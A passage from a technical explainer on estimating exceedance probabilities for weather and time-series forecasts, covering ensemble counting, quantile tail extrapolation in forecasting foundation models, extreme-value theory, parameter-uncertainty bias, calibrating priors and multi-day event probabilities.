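When no samples exceed the threshold, k/M = 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though p may be above zero. It is better to find the largest p that could plausibly have produced no exceedances. With 50 samples, the chance of no exceedances is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p reaches 0.058, so a count of zero is compatible with a probability of nearly 6%. This upper limit is approximately 3/M.

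All of this concerns sampling error only. If the ensemble is biased or too narrow, as in the EMOS example, adding members makes the estimated probability more precise but does not correct it.

### Getting more out of a small sample

A larger sample reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many samples. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that users of a sampling model can choose the number of samples, M, when they run it, but that computing and storage requirements grow with M. Quadrupling M is practical for a fast statistical simulation but often impractical for a physical weather model.

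Plotting-position corrections adjust the count instead. On average, the highest of M independent draws has an exceedance probability of 1/(M + 1), the second highest 2/(M + 1), and so on. A threshold with k members above it lies between two of these positions, so a reasonable estimate is from k/(M + 1) to (k + 1)/(M + 1). A common variant is (k + 1)/(M + 2), which is the average exceedance probability given the count if all probabilities were equally plausible beforehand. With no exceedances among 50 members, it gives 0.019 rather than zero.

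That prior assumption strongly affects the estimates for rare events. In the running temperature example, where the chance of exceeding 35°C is 0.023, the (k + 1)/(M + 2) estimate averages 0.041. The estimate also does not depend on how far the threshold is above the highest member. If no member is above 35°C, the estimated chance is 0.019 for exceeding either 35°C or 60°C.

Smoothing uses the members' actual values by replacing each member with a narrow distribution centred on it. The exceedance probability is then the average of these distributions' survival functions at the threshold, as for any mixture. If the hottest of 50 members is 34.6°C and the narrow distributions are normal with standard deviation 0.5°C, that member alone contributes 0.212/50, or 0.004, to the chance of exceeding 35°C, whereas counting would give zero. The user has to choose the width of the distributions, and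 for thresholds above the hottest member, the probability depends almost entirely on that choice.

Fitting one distribution to all the members can make the estimate more precise. A normal distribution fitted to 50 members gives the chance of exceeding 35°C about as precisely as counting does with 127 members, and the chance of exceeding 37°C about as precisely as counting does with about 620. The gain comes from assuming that the members in the middle can be used to estimate the tail. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed data will distort the tail.

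Analysts can use importance sampling when they control the simulation. They draw from a different distribution g that produces more extreme outcomes, and weight each draw by f(x)/g(x), where f is the original density. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the draws above t, divided by M. In the temperature example, we could centre the draws on 35°C instead of 31°C. About half of them would then exceed the threshold, each with a small weight. The method needs a known density ratio, so it can't be applied to 50 members that someone else has already produced. If g is poorly chosen, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate.

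| Estimate of the chance of exceeding 35°C (true value 0.023) | Standard error | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, 50 members | 0.021 | independent draws |
| Counting, 5,000 members | 0.002 | independent draws |
| Normal fitted to 50 members | 0.013 | the distribution is normal |
| Importance sampling, 50 draws centred on 35°C | 0.005 | the density ratio is known |

### Interpolating between quantiles

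A quantile forecast gives points on the CDF. To find the probability at a threshold t, take the neighbouring quantiles on either side of it, with values x₁ < t < x₂ and levels q₁ < q₂. Linear interpolation gives

S(t) ≈ 1 − q₁ − (q₂ − q₁) × (t − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the temperature forecast consists of nine quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. The 0.8 quantile is 32.68°C and the 0.9 quantile is 33.56°C. A threshold of 33°C is 36% of the way from the first to the second, so linear interpolation gives a CDF value of about 0.836 and an exceedance probability of 0.164. This is slightly higher than the exact value of 0.159 because linear interpolation spreads the probability evenly between the two quantiles, whereas in an upper tail more of it lies near the lower one.

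The formula works only if the quantiles do not decrease as the level rises. Models that predict each level separately sometimes put the 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile, and forecasters usually fix this by sorting the quantiles. If several quantiles are equal, as when the rain forecast is zero at every level up to 0.7, the distribution has a point mass at that value and the CDF jumps there.

The 35°C threshold is above the highest of the nine quantiles, so we can tell only that the exceedance probability is between 0 and 0.1.

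This is because developers train these models with the pinball loss. For level q, the loss is q per unit when the outcome is above the forecast quantile and 1 − q per unit when it is below. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the expected loss, per unit raised, by q times the chance that the outcome is above, and increases it by (1 − q) times the chance that it is below. These effects balance when a share q of outcomes is below. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training signal has the same size however large the miss. A day that reaches 34°C therefore pushes the 0.9 quantile of 33.56°C upwards as much as a day that reaches 45°C, so the quantile reflects how often outcomes exceed it but not by how much.

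To estimate probabilities beyond the 0.9 quantile, the user has to assume a shape for the tail. A normal distribution through the median and the 0.9 quantile gives an exceedance probability of 0.023 at 35°C, which is correct here because the example forecast is normal. An exponential tail through the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles gives 0.034. At 37°C the two methods give 0.0013 and 0.0075, which differ by a factor of more than five.

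### A test of tail quantiles: t0

Time-series foundation models are trained on a large collection of series so that they can forecast new ones without refitting. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a user requests quantiles that such a model doesn't produce. Its model, t0-alpha, outputs the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles. The software released with it interpolates linearly between these levels. Outside their range it clamps, which means it returns the nearest available quantile, so a request for the 0.99 quantile gets the 0.9 quantile.

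The team ran the model on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from seven domains, and counted how often outcomes fell below each requested quantile. The observed share was within 0.014 of the requested level at all eleven levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the interpolated levels were no worse than the original five.

Outside that range, the team compared clamping with exponential tails. They added the tails after training, without changing the model, and made each one pass through the two outermost quantiles on its side.

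| Requested level | Share of outcomes below, clamped | Share of outcomes below, exponential tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.109 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.948 |
| 0.98 | 0.893 | 0.975 |
| 0.99 | 0.893 | 0.984 |

For someone who needs exceedance probabilities, clamping is worse than an error message. In the temperature example, a clamped 0.99 quantile would be 33.56°C, and the user would conclude that the chance of exceeding 33.56°C is 1% when it is 10%. In the benchmark, outcomes exceeded the clamped 0.99 quantile 10.7% of the time. The exponential tails reduced this to 1.6% and roughly halved the pinball loss at the 0.01 and 0.99 levels.

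Perez-Diaz and colleagues had called this kind of extrapolation unreliable and recommended retraining instead. The t0 result is better than that advice suggests, but 1.6% is still 60% more exceedances than a user would expect, and it is an average over very different series. In an independent evaluation in the same paper, the company Macrocosm tested the model on hourly electricity prices in Texas. The model's 80% intervals contained only 74% of prices and missed the extreme spikes. An exponential tail attached to quantiles that are already too close together will probably be too short as well.

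Meyer and colleagues also compared t0-alpha with three other models on 12 of the tasks. Amazon's Chronos-2 learns the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles in training. The first version of Toto, from the software company Datadog, outputs a parametric distribution, from which its software draws 256 samples. TiRex, developed in Linz, outputs nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and returns the nearest of these when asked for a quantile outside that range. The last column gives the share of outcomes that fell between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. This share should be 0.80.

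| Model | Below 0.01 quantile | Below 0.05 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t0-alpha, clamped | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.798 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.947 | 0.984 | 0.744 |
| TiRex | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.794 |
| Toto, first version | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.783 |

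Chronos-2 has the best upper tail, with 1.6% of outcomes above its 0.99 quantile, where 1% is expected, compared with 2.4% for both Toto and t0-alpha with added tails. It does less well in the middle, with 15.8% of outcomes below its 0.1 quantile instead of 10%, so the better model depends on the threshold. Toto's sampling took about two hours on these tasks, while adding exponential tails to t0-alpha only means applying a formula to five numbers. Even 256 samples are not many for estimating the upper tail, since only two or three should lie above the 0.99 quantile.

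### What current models output

Quantiles at fixed levels have become the usual output. Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified 53 models published up to October 2025, of which 28 gave only point forecasts and seven gave quantiles. A year later, *Timestral* (2026) describes a quantile output as common, and Meyer and colleagues write that most models now have one. Quantiles take less computation than samples, but they describe each time step separately, so they don't by themselves determine probabilities for a whole period.

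The models differ in how far into the tail their quantiles reach. Google's TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), and Toto 2.0 covers the same range. Khwaja and colleagues replaced the first Toto's parametric distribution because it became numerically unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. Toto 2.0 is more accurate overall, but a user who needs a 2% exceedance probability has to add a tail, which the first version supplied.

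Other recent models reach 0.99:

- Chronos-2 outputs 21 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99, and interpolates linearly between them, as Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, explain.
- t0-beta, the successor to t0-alpha, also outputs 21 levels over that range.
- TiRex-2 has 99 evenly spaced levels from 0.01 to 0.99, according to Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*.
- The model in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) has the same 99 levels and builds each quantile by adding increments, which keeps them in order.

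A finer grid of quantile levels helps mainly by reducing interpolation error. For the normal temperature forecast, Chronos-2's levels would put 35°C between the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles, and linear interpolation would give an exceedance probability of 0.029. With 99 levels it would give 0.023, which is correct to three decimal places. At 37°C, we could conclude only that the probability is below 1% with either grid. None of these models has a 0.999 level, which corresponds to an exceedance probability of 1 in 1,000.

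### Prediction intervals and conformal predictive distributions

Some forecasts come as a prediction interval with guaranteed coverage, and conformal prediction is a popular way to make one. In the simplest version, the forecaster collects the absolute errors of past forecasts not used in training, finds the value that about 90% of them stay below, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of the new point forecast. If past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the interval will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time.

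Suppose this gives a 90% interval from 27.7°C to 34.3°C. The guarantee applies to both ends together, so the misses could all be above the interval or all below it. Even if the 90% applies to this particular day, the chance of exceeding 34.3°C could be anything from 0 to 10%, not necessarily 5%. Coverage alone doesn't narrow the probability of exceeding 33°C at all, because that threshold is inside the interval.

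The guarantee also holds only on average over many forecasts. An interval can contain 98% of outcomes on calm days and 60% on stormy days and still reach 90% overall, but the user probably cares most about the stormy days. For these reasons, Perez-Diaz and colleagues rate conformal intervals as unsuitable for estimating event probabilities.

Conformal predictive distributions, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2017, fix the first problem by keeping the sign of each error. The method adds each of n past errors (outcome minus forecast) to the new point forecast, giving n values that can be treated much like an ensemble. If k of them are above t, the exceedance probability lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1), by the same ranking argument as for plotting positions. For a point forecast of 31°C and 199 past errors, of which four were greater than 4°C, the chance of exceeding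 35°C is between 0.020 and 0.025.

This gives a probability for any threshold without assuming a distribution family. Under exchangeability, outcomes will exceed the distribution's 0.95 quantile about 5% of the time, and other quantiles at their corresponding rates. The guarantee holds only on average over forecasts, and seasons or a changing climate can break exchangeability. The simple version also gives every day the same spread. Forecasters can improve on this by dividing each error by the spread predicted for that day.

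The resolution depends on the number of past errors, just as it depends on the number of members in an ensemble. With 199 errors, a threshold above all the shifted values gets a probability between 0 and 0.005. Narrowing that range to between 0 and 0.001 would take 999 errors, or nearly three years of daily forecasts.

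## How much does the answer depend on the assumed tail and the estimated parameters?

A distribution can fit most of the data well and still give a badly wrong chance of exceeding a high threshold. The four distributions in this table all have mean 0 and variance 1:

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.0013 | 0.00003 |
| Logistic | 0.140 | 0.026 | 0.0043 | 0.0007 |
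| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.0066 | 0.0024 |
| Gumbel | 0.144 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.0033 |

At two standard deviations above the mean, the exceedance probabilities from the normal, logistic and Student t distributions agree to within about 15%. At four, the smallest and largest probabilities differ by a factor of 100. For the temperature forecast with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C, the chance of passing 39°C, which is four standard deviations above the mean, is 1 in 32,000 with a normal distribution and 1 in 300 with a Gumbel.

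### Light, exponential, heavy and bounded tails

These probabilities diverge because the tails shrink differently. The normal has a light tail, which shrinks faster further out. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 standard deviations divides the probability by 43, and raising it from 4 to 5 divides it by 110. The logistic and Gumbel have exponential tails, so each further standard deviation divides the probability by nearly the same factor, about 6.1 for the logistic and 3.6 for the Gumbel.

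The Student t has a heavy tail, which follows a power law. With 4 degrees of freedom, doubling a high threshold divides the exceedance probability by about 2⁴, or 16. A heavy tail eventually exceeds any exponential one, but perhaps only beyond the threshold of interest. At 4 standard deviations above the mean, the Gumbel, which has an exponential tail, has a higher exceedance probability than the Student t, but at 8 the Student t's is nine times the Gumbel's. A bounded tail, such as that of a GEV with a negative shape parameter, ends at a maximum value.

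Data from the middle of the distribution can't determine which kind of tail applies. With 100 independent observations, we would expect only 0.33 to be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean even under the Gumbel, and there is a 72% chance that none are. If we took any fitted distribution and rearranged only the probability above the largest observation, the likelihood of the data would stay the same, so no test of fit could distinguish the two versions. The shape of the far tail therefore has to be assumed, usually on the basis of extreme-value theory.

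### The theorem behind the generalised Pareto tail

The central limit theorem gives a reason to use the normal distribution for averages, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Extreme-value theory has a similar result for the amounts by which values pass a high threshold u. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, state it as follows. Under mild conditions, there is a positive scale σ_u, which depends on u, such that

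P((Y − u)/σ_u > x | Y > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

for x > 0, as u approaches the highest value that Y can take, or infinity if there is no such value. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side is exp(−x). This is the generalised Pareto survival function, so two numbers, σ_u and ξ, are enough to describe the excesses over a high threshold.

Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, call a tail short if ξ is negative, light if ξ is zero and heavy if ξ is positive. The normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions all have ξ = 0, although they differ greatly at 4 standard deviations. The Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/4.

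For a Pareto distribution the result is exact. Its survival function is proportional to t^(−α), so the chance that Y exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is

(u/(u + y))^α = (1 + y/u)^(−α),

which is generalised Pareto with ξ = 1/α and σ_u = u/α.

For a normal distribution, the limit is a poor approximation at ordinary thresholds. Belzile and Davison note that the excesses approach an exponential distribution so slowly that the shape parameter is negative in practice. Their formula for the shape near a threshold u is the slope of the reciprocal hazard, r(u) = S(u)/f(u), where f is the density. For a standard normal, this slope is u × r(u) − 1, which is −0.16 at u = 2, −0.09 at u = 3 and still −0.05 at u = 4.

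The next table compares the true exceedance probabilities of a standard normal with those from two generalised Pareto tails that replace it above 2. Both tails have scale r(2) = 0.42.

| Threshold | True probability | Generalised Pareto, shape −0.16 | Limiting exponential, shape 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 |

With the local shape, the generalised Pareto gives a probability about 14% too low at 3 and just over a ninth of the true value at 4. With the limiting shape, it gives six times the true value at 4. The generalised Pareto is therefore more reliable a little above the threshold than far beyond it.

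Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, stress that more data alone doesn't remove the approximation error. The theorem holds only in the limit, so the generalised Pareto is slightly wrong at any fixed threshold. To remove the error, the analyst has to raise the threshold as the sample grows.

### Splicing the tail and choosing the threshold

To turn the theorem into an exceedance probability, we use the generalised Pareto as the upper part of a spliced distribution, as described earlier:

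S(t) ≈ S(u) × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ_u)^(−1/ξ) for t > u.

Hydrologists and statisticians call this approach peaks over threshold. S(u) can come from a distribution fitted to the values below u, or from the share of observations above u. Belzile and Davison prefer to estimate the share separately unless the distribution below u fits well, because a poor fit to the middle of the data can distort the tail estimate.

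A low threshold u can bias the tail by including values that aren't extreme, while a high one leaves few values for estimating ξ. Under maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n_u, where n_u is the number of values above u. With 100 such values and ξ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.11, so an exponential tail (ξ = 0) would be hard to distinguish from one with ξ = 0.2.

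Analysts often look for a range of thresholds over which the fitted tail is stable. If the excesses over u are generalised Pareto, the excesses over any higher threshold v are too, with the same ξ and with scale σ_u + ξ(v − u). Above u, estimates of ξ should therefore stay roughly constant, and the average excess should change linearly with the threshold. Plots of these quantities against the threshold are hard to read because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data.

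Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing u and tested many of them in simulations. None was best across all distributions. They also applied the procedures to 3,311 rainy summer days in Padova, from 1878 to 2016. Four of the thresholds that different procedures chose give the following results, with approximate standard errors from the formula above:

| Threshold (mm) | Days above it | Shape ξ | Approximate standard error of ξ | 100-year level (mm) |
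| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.58 | 663 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 109.5 |
| 22.49 | 332 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 114.8 |
| 37.93 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 124.6 |
| 53.09 | 34 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 117.4 |

The 100-year levels differ by only 14%, but the probabilities of more extreme rainfall differ much more. These figures imply that the chance that a summer has a day with more than 200 mm is about 1 in 5,000 with the lowest threshold and about 1 in 600 with the threshold of 37.93 mm. An analyst who reports one of these numbers should also report how it changes with u. Belzile and Davison observe that many analysts ignore this uncertainty once they have picked a threshold.

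### The danger of a negative shape parameter

A GEV with negative ξ has an upper limit, above which the forecast probability is exactly zero. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) describes a GEV forecast of heat extremes with an upper limit of 312.3 K (39.15°C), but the temperature reached 312.6 K. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, so this single event made the forecasts' total score infinite. A blended version of the GEV, which has no sharp upper limit, gave the event a small positive probability.

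Estimating an endpoint from a sample predictably produces such failures. The fitted endpoint is below the true one in roughly half of all samples, according to *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025). For a GEV with a trend in its location, the chance that the next value passes the fitted endpoint is about 5% with 10 observations and 0.1% with 200. Even the smaller chance matters to an engineer designing for a 1,000-year event, which also has a 0.1% probability in any given year.

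A physical limit may well exist, but a fitted endpoint is a weak estimate of it. Forecasters can avoid wrongly assigning zero probability beyond that endpoint by setting ξ to 0, or by averaging over many plausible values of ξ, some of which imply no endpoint.

### Objections to relying on the limit theorem

Weather records often break the theorem's assumptions. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, give several reasons for caution:

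- Temperature and rainfall have seasonal cycles, so a year's maximum is the largest of many values from different distributions.
- A year may contain too few effectively independent values for the limit to be a good approximation.
- If the forecaster models a trend wrongly, the error distorts the distribution around the trend.
- Natural variability over several years can also change the distribution.
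- A short record may not contain enough information to estimate a shape parameter as well as a location and a scale.

Using only one season, as in the Padova example, reduces the seasonal problem but leaves less data. Jewson and colleagues suggest comparing the GEV and generalised Pareto with simpler distributions, using a measure such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores fit with a penalty for extra parameters.

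Their simulations support this for very short records. When they drew samples of 25 values from a GEV with shape −0.25, Bayesian forecasts with a normal distribution gave more reliable tail probabilities than Bayesian forecasts with a GEV. When the true shape was −0.01, the Gumbel did better than the GEV. But the AIC mostly reflects the fit in the middle of the data, so it can't show which candidate distribution has the right far tail.

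### Why estimated parameters make the tail too thin

Even if the chosen distribution family is right, its parameters are estimates. A plug-in forecast treats them as the true values, which usually makes the probabilities of exceeding high thresholds too small.

For normal data we can calculate the correction exactly. Suppose we have n independent values with sample mean ȳ and sample standard deviation s, where s² has the usual denominator n − 1. The next value Y has variance σ², and ȳ has variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so Y − ȳ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The ratio (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of Y − ȳ. Dividing by s instead of σ therefore gives a Student t variable:

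(Y − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The distribution of this t variable does not depend on the unknown μ and σ. Y exceeds ȳ + ks exactly when the t variable exceeds k/√(1 + 1/n). With 20 observations and k = 3, the t variable has 19 degrees of freedom and exceeds 2.93 with probability 0.0043. The plug-in probability is 0.00135, so new values exceed this level about three times as often as the plug-in forecast implies.

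| Number of observations | Chance of exceeding the sample mean plus 3s |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0094 |
| 20 | 0.0043 |
| 50 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.0018 |
| Plug-in, any number | 0.00135 |

Most of the correction comes from uncertainty in the standard deviation. With 20 observations, allowing only for the uncertain mean would raise the probability to 0.0017. The correction grows with the threshold. At four sample standard deviations above the mean, the probability is 0.00048, or 15 times the plug-in value.

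### How often do new values pass a "200-year" level?

Jewson and colleagues measured the same effect for 12 distributions. For each one, they fixed the true parameters and generated 5,000 samples of 50 values, each representing 50 years of annual maxima. They fitted the distribution to each sample by maximum likelihood and calculated return levels. They used the true distribution to find the probability of exceeding each estimated level, and averaged these probabilities over the samples. They ran the procedure three times to check that the averages were stable.

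| Stated return period (years) | Actual return period, normal | Actual return period, GEV with shape −0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 100 | 74 | 59 |
| 150 | 106 | 76 |
| 200 | 135 | 89 |

New values exceeded the GEV's 200-year levels at 2.24 times the stated rate. Other ways of estimating the parameters, such as the unbiased variance for the normal and probability-weighted moments for the GEV, helped only slightly, because they also produce a single set of parameters.

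Errors in the estimated parameters don't cancel out, because a level that is too low adds more exceedances than one that is equally too high removes. Take an exponential distribution with a true mean of 1. The plug-in level with a 1% exceedance probability is 4.6 times the sample mean. If the sample mean is 0.7, the true chance of exceeding that level is 4.0%. If it is 1.3, the chance is 0.25%. The average of the two is 2.1%. Averaged over all possible samples of 10 values, the chance is about 2.3%.

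The bias is larger with smaller samples and more parameters. In one of the GEV cases in *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts*, a stated 1-in-500 event had an actual probability between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 when the sample had 10 values. With 100 values and a true shape of 0, a stated 1-in-200 event had an actual probability of about 1 in 130. Letting the location, scale and shape each depend on a predictor raised that probability to about 1 in 70. This is a concern for climate studies, which often add such predictors to records of 30 to 130 years.

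All these simulations fit the same distribution family that generated the data, so they measure the effect of uncertain parameters but not the error that a wrong family would add.

### Calibrating priors

A Bayesian forecast allows for parameter uncertainty by averaging the survival function over the plausible parameter values θ:

S(t) = ∫ S(t | θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

The weight p(θ | data), called the posterior, is proportional to the likelihood of the data multiplied by a prior, which describes how plausible each θ was beforehand. Jewson and colleagues choose the prior to make the stated probabilities match the frequencies of new outcomes, and call it a calibrating prior.

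Some families have a prior that does this exactly. Shifting and rescaling can turn any normal distribution into any other, in exactly one way. Severini, Mukerjee and Ghosh showed in 2002 that whenever a family has a set of transformations with this property, the right Haar prior gives exact agreement, whatever the true parameters. For a location μ and a scale σ, this prior is proportional to 1/σ. With normal data it gives the Student t distribution derived above.

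The exact result holds for the exponential, normal, log-normal, logistic, Cauchy, Gumbel and Weibull distributions, and for the GEV if its shape is known. It also holds when the location parameter has a linear trend. Some of these families have no closed formula for the average, and the fast approximation that Jewson and colleagues use leaves a small error.

The GEV and generalised Pareto with unknown shape ξ are harder. No shift or rescaling can change ξ, so no right Haar prior exists for them, and Jewson and colleagues tried several alternatives. The best, 1/σ combined with a flat prior on the shape, was nearly exact with 100 observations and less accurate with 25. Fixing the shape at its maximum likelihood estimate and averaging only over location and scale left a large bias. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that doesn't depend on how the model is parameterised, did worse than maximum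 likelihood for the GEV.

McRobie (2014), in *A Noninformative Bayes-like Approach to Probability-Preserving Prediction of Extremes*, similarly separates exact from approximate cases. The 1/σ prior preserves probability exactly for every location-scale family, but the argument fails when the tail shape ξ is unknown. For that case, McRobie proposes a prior on ξ proportional to 1/√(1 + ξ²), which gives less weight to extreme shapes than a flat prior.

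Calibrating priors also assume independent data. Three high temperatures from a three-day heatwave provide less information than three from separate hot days. Carl and colleagues show that a Bayesian analysis that ignores this dependence gives intervals with the wrong coverage, even in large samples, and develop a correction.

### The De Bilt heatwave

Jewson and colleagues applied their method to 122 years of annual maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands. They estimated the return period of the 2018 heatwave (29.7°C) in the climate of 2022. The location parameter in each model depended on global mean temperature.

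| Model | AIC weight (%) | Method | Return period (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEV | 24.8 | maximum likelihood | 90 |
| GEV | 24.8 | calibrating prior | 52 |
| Normal | 34.3 | calibrating prior | 44 |
| Logistic | 21.9 | calibrating prior | 34 |

(One passage of the paper swaps the figures for the GEV and the logistic. The order here follows its conclusions, and fits its finding that the normal gives shorter return periods than the GEV.)

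Allowing for parameter uncertainty raised the GEV's yearly probability from 1.1% to 1.9%. Replacing the GEV with one of the other two families then raised it to 2.3% or 2.9%. Even with more than a century of data, the AIC weights, which add up to 100% over all the models considered, give no strong reason to prefer one of these three families. The weights do rule out the Gumbel, whose weight was 0.1%.

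The maximum likelihood GEV had a shape of −0.32. Its other parameters and the 90-year return period imply an upper limit of about 31°C in the 2022 climate, little more than a degree above a temperature that had already occurred. Jewson and colleagues prefer the normal distribution with a calibrating prior, but acknowledge that the choice is subjective. The range from 34 to 52 years is a more useful answer than any one of the three.

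### Are Bayesian tail probabilities always higher?

Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi (2023), in *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates*, claim that they are. Their motivating case is the rainfall of December 1999 in Venezuela, when 410.4 mm fell in a day and an estimated 30,000 people died. They reproduce these return periods from an earlier study:

| Model | Data | Plug-in (years) | Bayesian (years) |
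| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel | without 1999 | 17,600,000 | 2,170,000 |
| GEV | without 1999 | 4,280 | 660 |
| Gumbel | with 1999 | 737,000 | 233,000 |
| GEV | with 1999 | 302 | 177 |

The Bayesian probability is higher than the plug-in probability in every row, but the choice of distribution family has a much larger effect here. Without the 1999 data, switching from plug-in to Bayesian estimates shortens the return period by a factor of six to eight, while switching from a Gumbel to a GEV shortens the plug-in return period by a factor of about 4,000.

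The argument for the general claim uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function evaluated at the average. At a high enough threshold, the survival function is convex in the parameters for many families, so averaging over the parameters raises it. For exponential data with sample mean ȳ and a prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the mean, the two estimates are

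Bayesian: (1 + t/(nȳ))^(−n); plug-in: exp(−t/ȳ).

The Bayesian exceedance probability is higher than the plug-in estimate at every positive threshold. With 20 observations and a threshold of ten times the sample mean, the Bayesian probability is 0.0003 and the plug-in estimate is 0.00005.

An informative prior can reverse the order, making the Bayesian probability smaller than the plug-in one. Suppose the 20 observations have mean 5, but the prior is equivalent to 100 earlier observations with mean 4. The Bayesian probability of exceeding 25 is then (1 + 25/500)^(−120), or 0.0029, while the plug-in probability from the 20 observations is 0.0067. The Bayesian probability is larger only at thresholds above about 212, where both probabilities are below 10⁻¹⁸.

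A prior that rules out any mean above 4 makes the Bayesian probability lower than exp(−t/5) at every threshold t, because exp(−t/λ) is then at most exp(−t/4). This contradicts the theorem as Shen and colleagues state it. In their proof, they treat the gap in Jensen's inequality as fixed while the threshold rises, but that gap also shrinks towards zero. Their claim is reasonable only for vague priors and high thresholds.

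Informative priors are common in practice because the shape parameter is hard to estimate. In *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026), the median standard error of the GEV shape was about 4.7 times that of the location and 7 times that of the scale. About 6.7% of stations had estimated shapes of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which the study treated as unstable or unrealistic. An informative prior on the shape greatly reduced the uncertainty, especially at stations with short records.

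Such a prior can lower a tail probability a lot. For generalised Pareto excesses with scale 10, the probability of going more than 100 above the threshold is 0.028 if the shape is 0.5 and 0.001 if it is 0.1. A forecaster whose prior pulls a shape estimate of 0.5 towards 0.1 will usually report a smaller probability than the plug-in forecast, and may well be right to.

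## What is the chance of exceeding the threshold at any time in a period?

Many users care about a whole period rather than a single day, such as whether a river will flood this week or whether a flood in the next 50 years will be too large for a bridge to withstand. The answer depends partly on whether exceedances tend to occur together, so the survival functions for the individual days aren't enough to determine it.

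Suppose each of the next seven days has a 5% chance of exceeding 34.3°C. If the days are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If the temperatures rise and fall together, so that either all seven days exceed it or none does, the chance is only 5%.

### The range that daily probabilities allow

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the exceedance probabilities for the n days, and let P be the chance of at least one exceedance. Then

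max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The lower bound holds because an exceedance on any one day is also an exceedance in the period. The upper bound holds because the sum counts a week with two hot days twice, so it can exceed P but never fall below it. In the example, P is therefore between 5% and 35%.

We can attain both bounds by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for the whole week. If day 1 is hot when the number is below 0.05, day 2 is hot when it is between 0.05 and 0.10, and so on, each day has a 5% chance of being hot and no week has two hot days, so P is 35%. If every day is instead hot when the number is below 0.05, P is 5%.

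The expected number of hot days is 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 in both cases. It also equals P multiplied by the average number of hot days in weeks that have any, so P falls as hot days cluster:

| Dependence between days | Chance of at least one hot day | Average number of hot days, if any |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never two in a week | 35% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 30% | 1.2 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 between all pairs | 20% | 1.7 |
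| Normal, correlation 0.8 between all pairs | 13% | 2.6 |
| All or none | 5% | 7.0 |

Weather tends to persist, so assuming independence usually overstates the chance of at least one exceedance. Over longer periods, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. For 30 days with a 5% chance each, P could be anything from 5% to 100%.

### What single-step forecasts leave out

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any set of two or more continuous single-step distributions, at least two joint distributions match all of them but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. The proof uses Sklar's theorem, which splits a joint distribution into the single-step CDFs and a copula C, a function that specifies the dependence:

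P(Y₁ ≤ y₁, …, Yₙ ≤ yₙ) = C(F₁(y₁), …, Fₙ(yₙ)).

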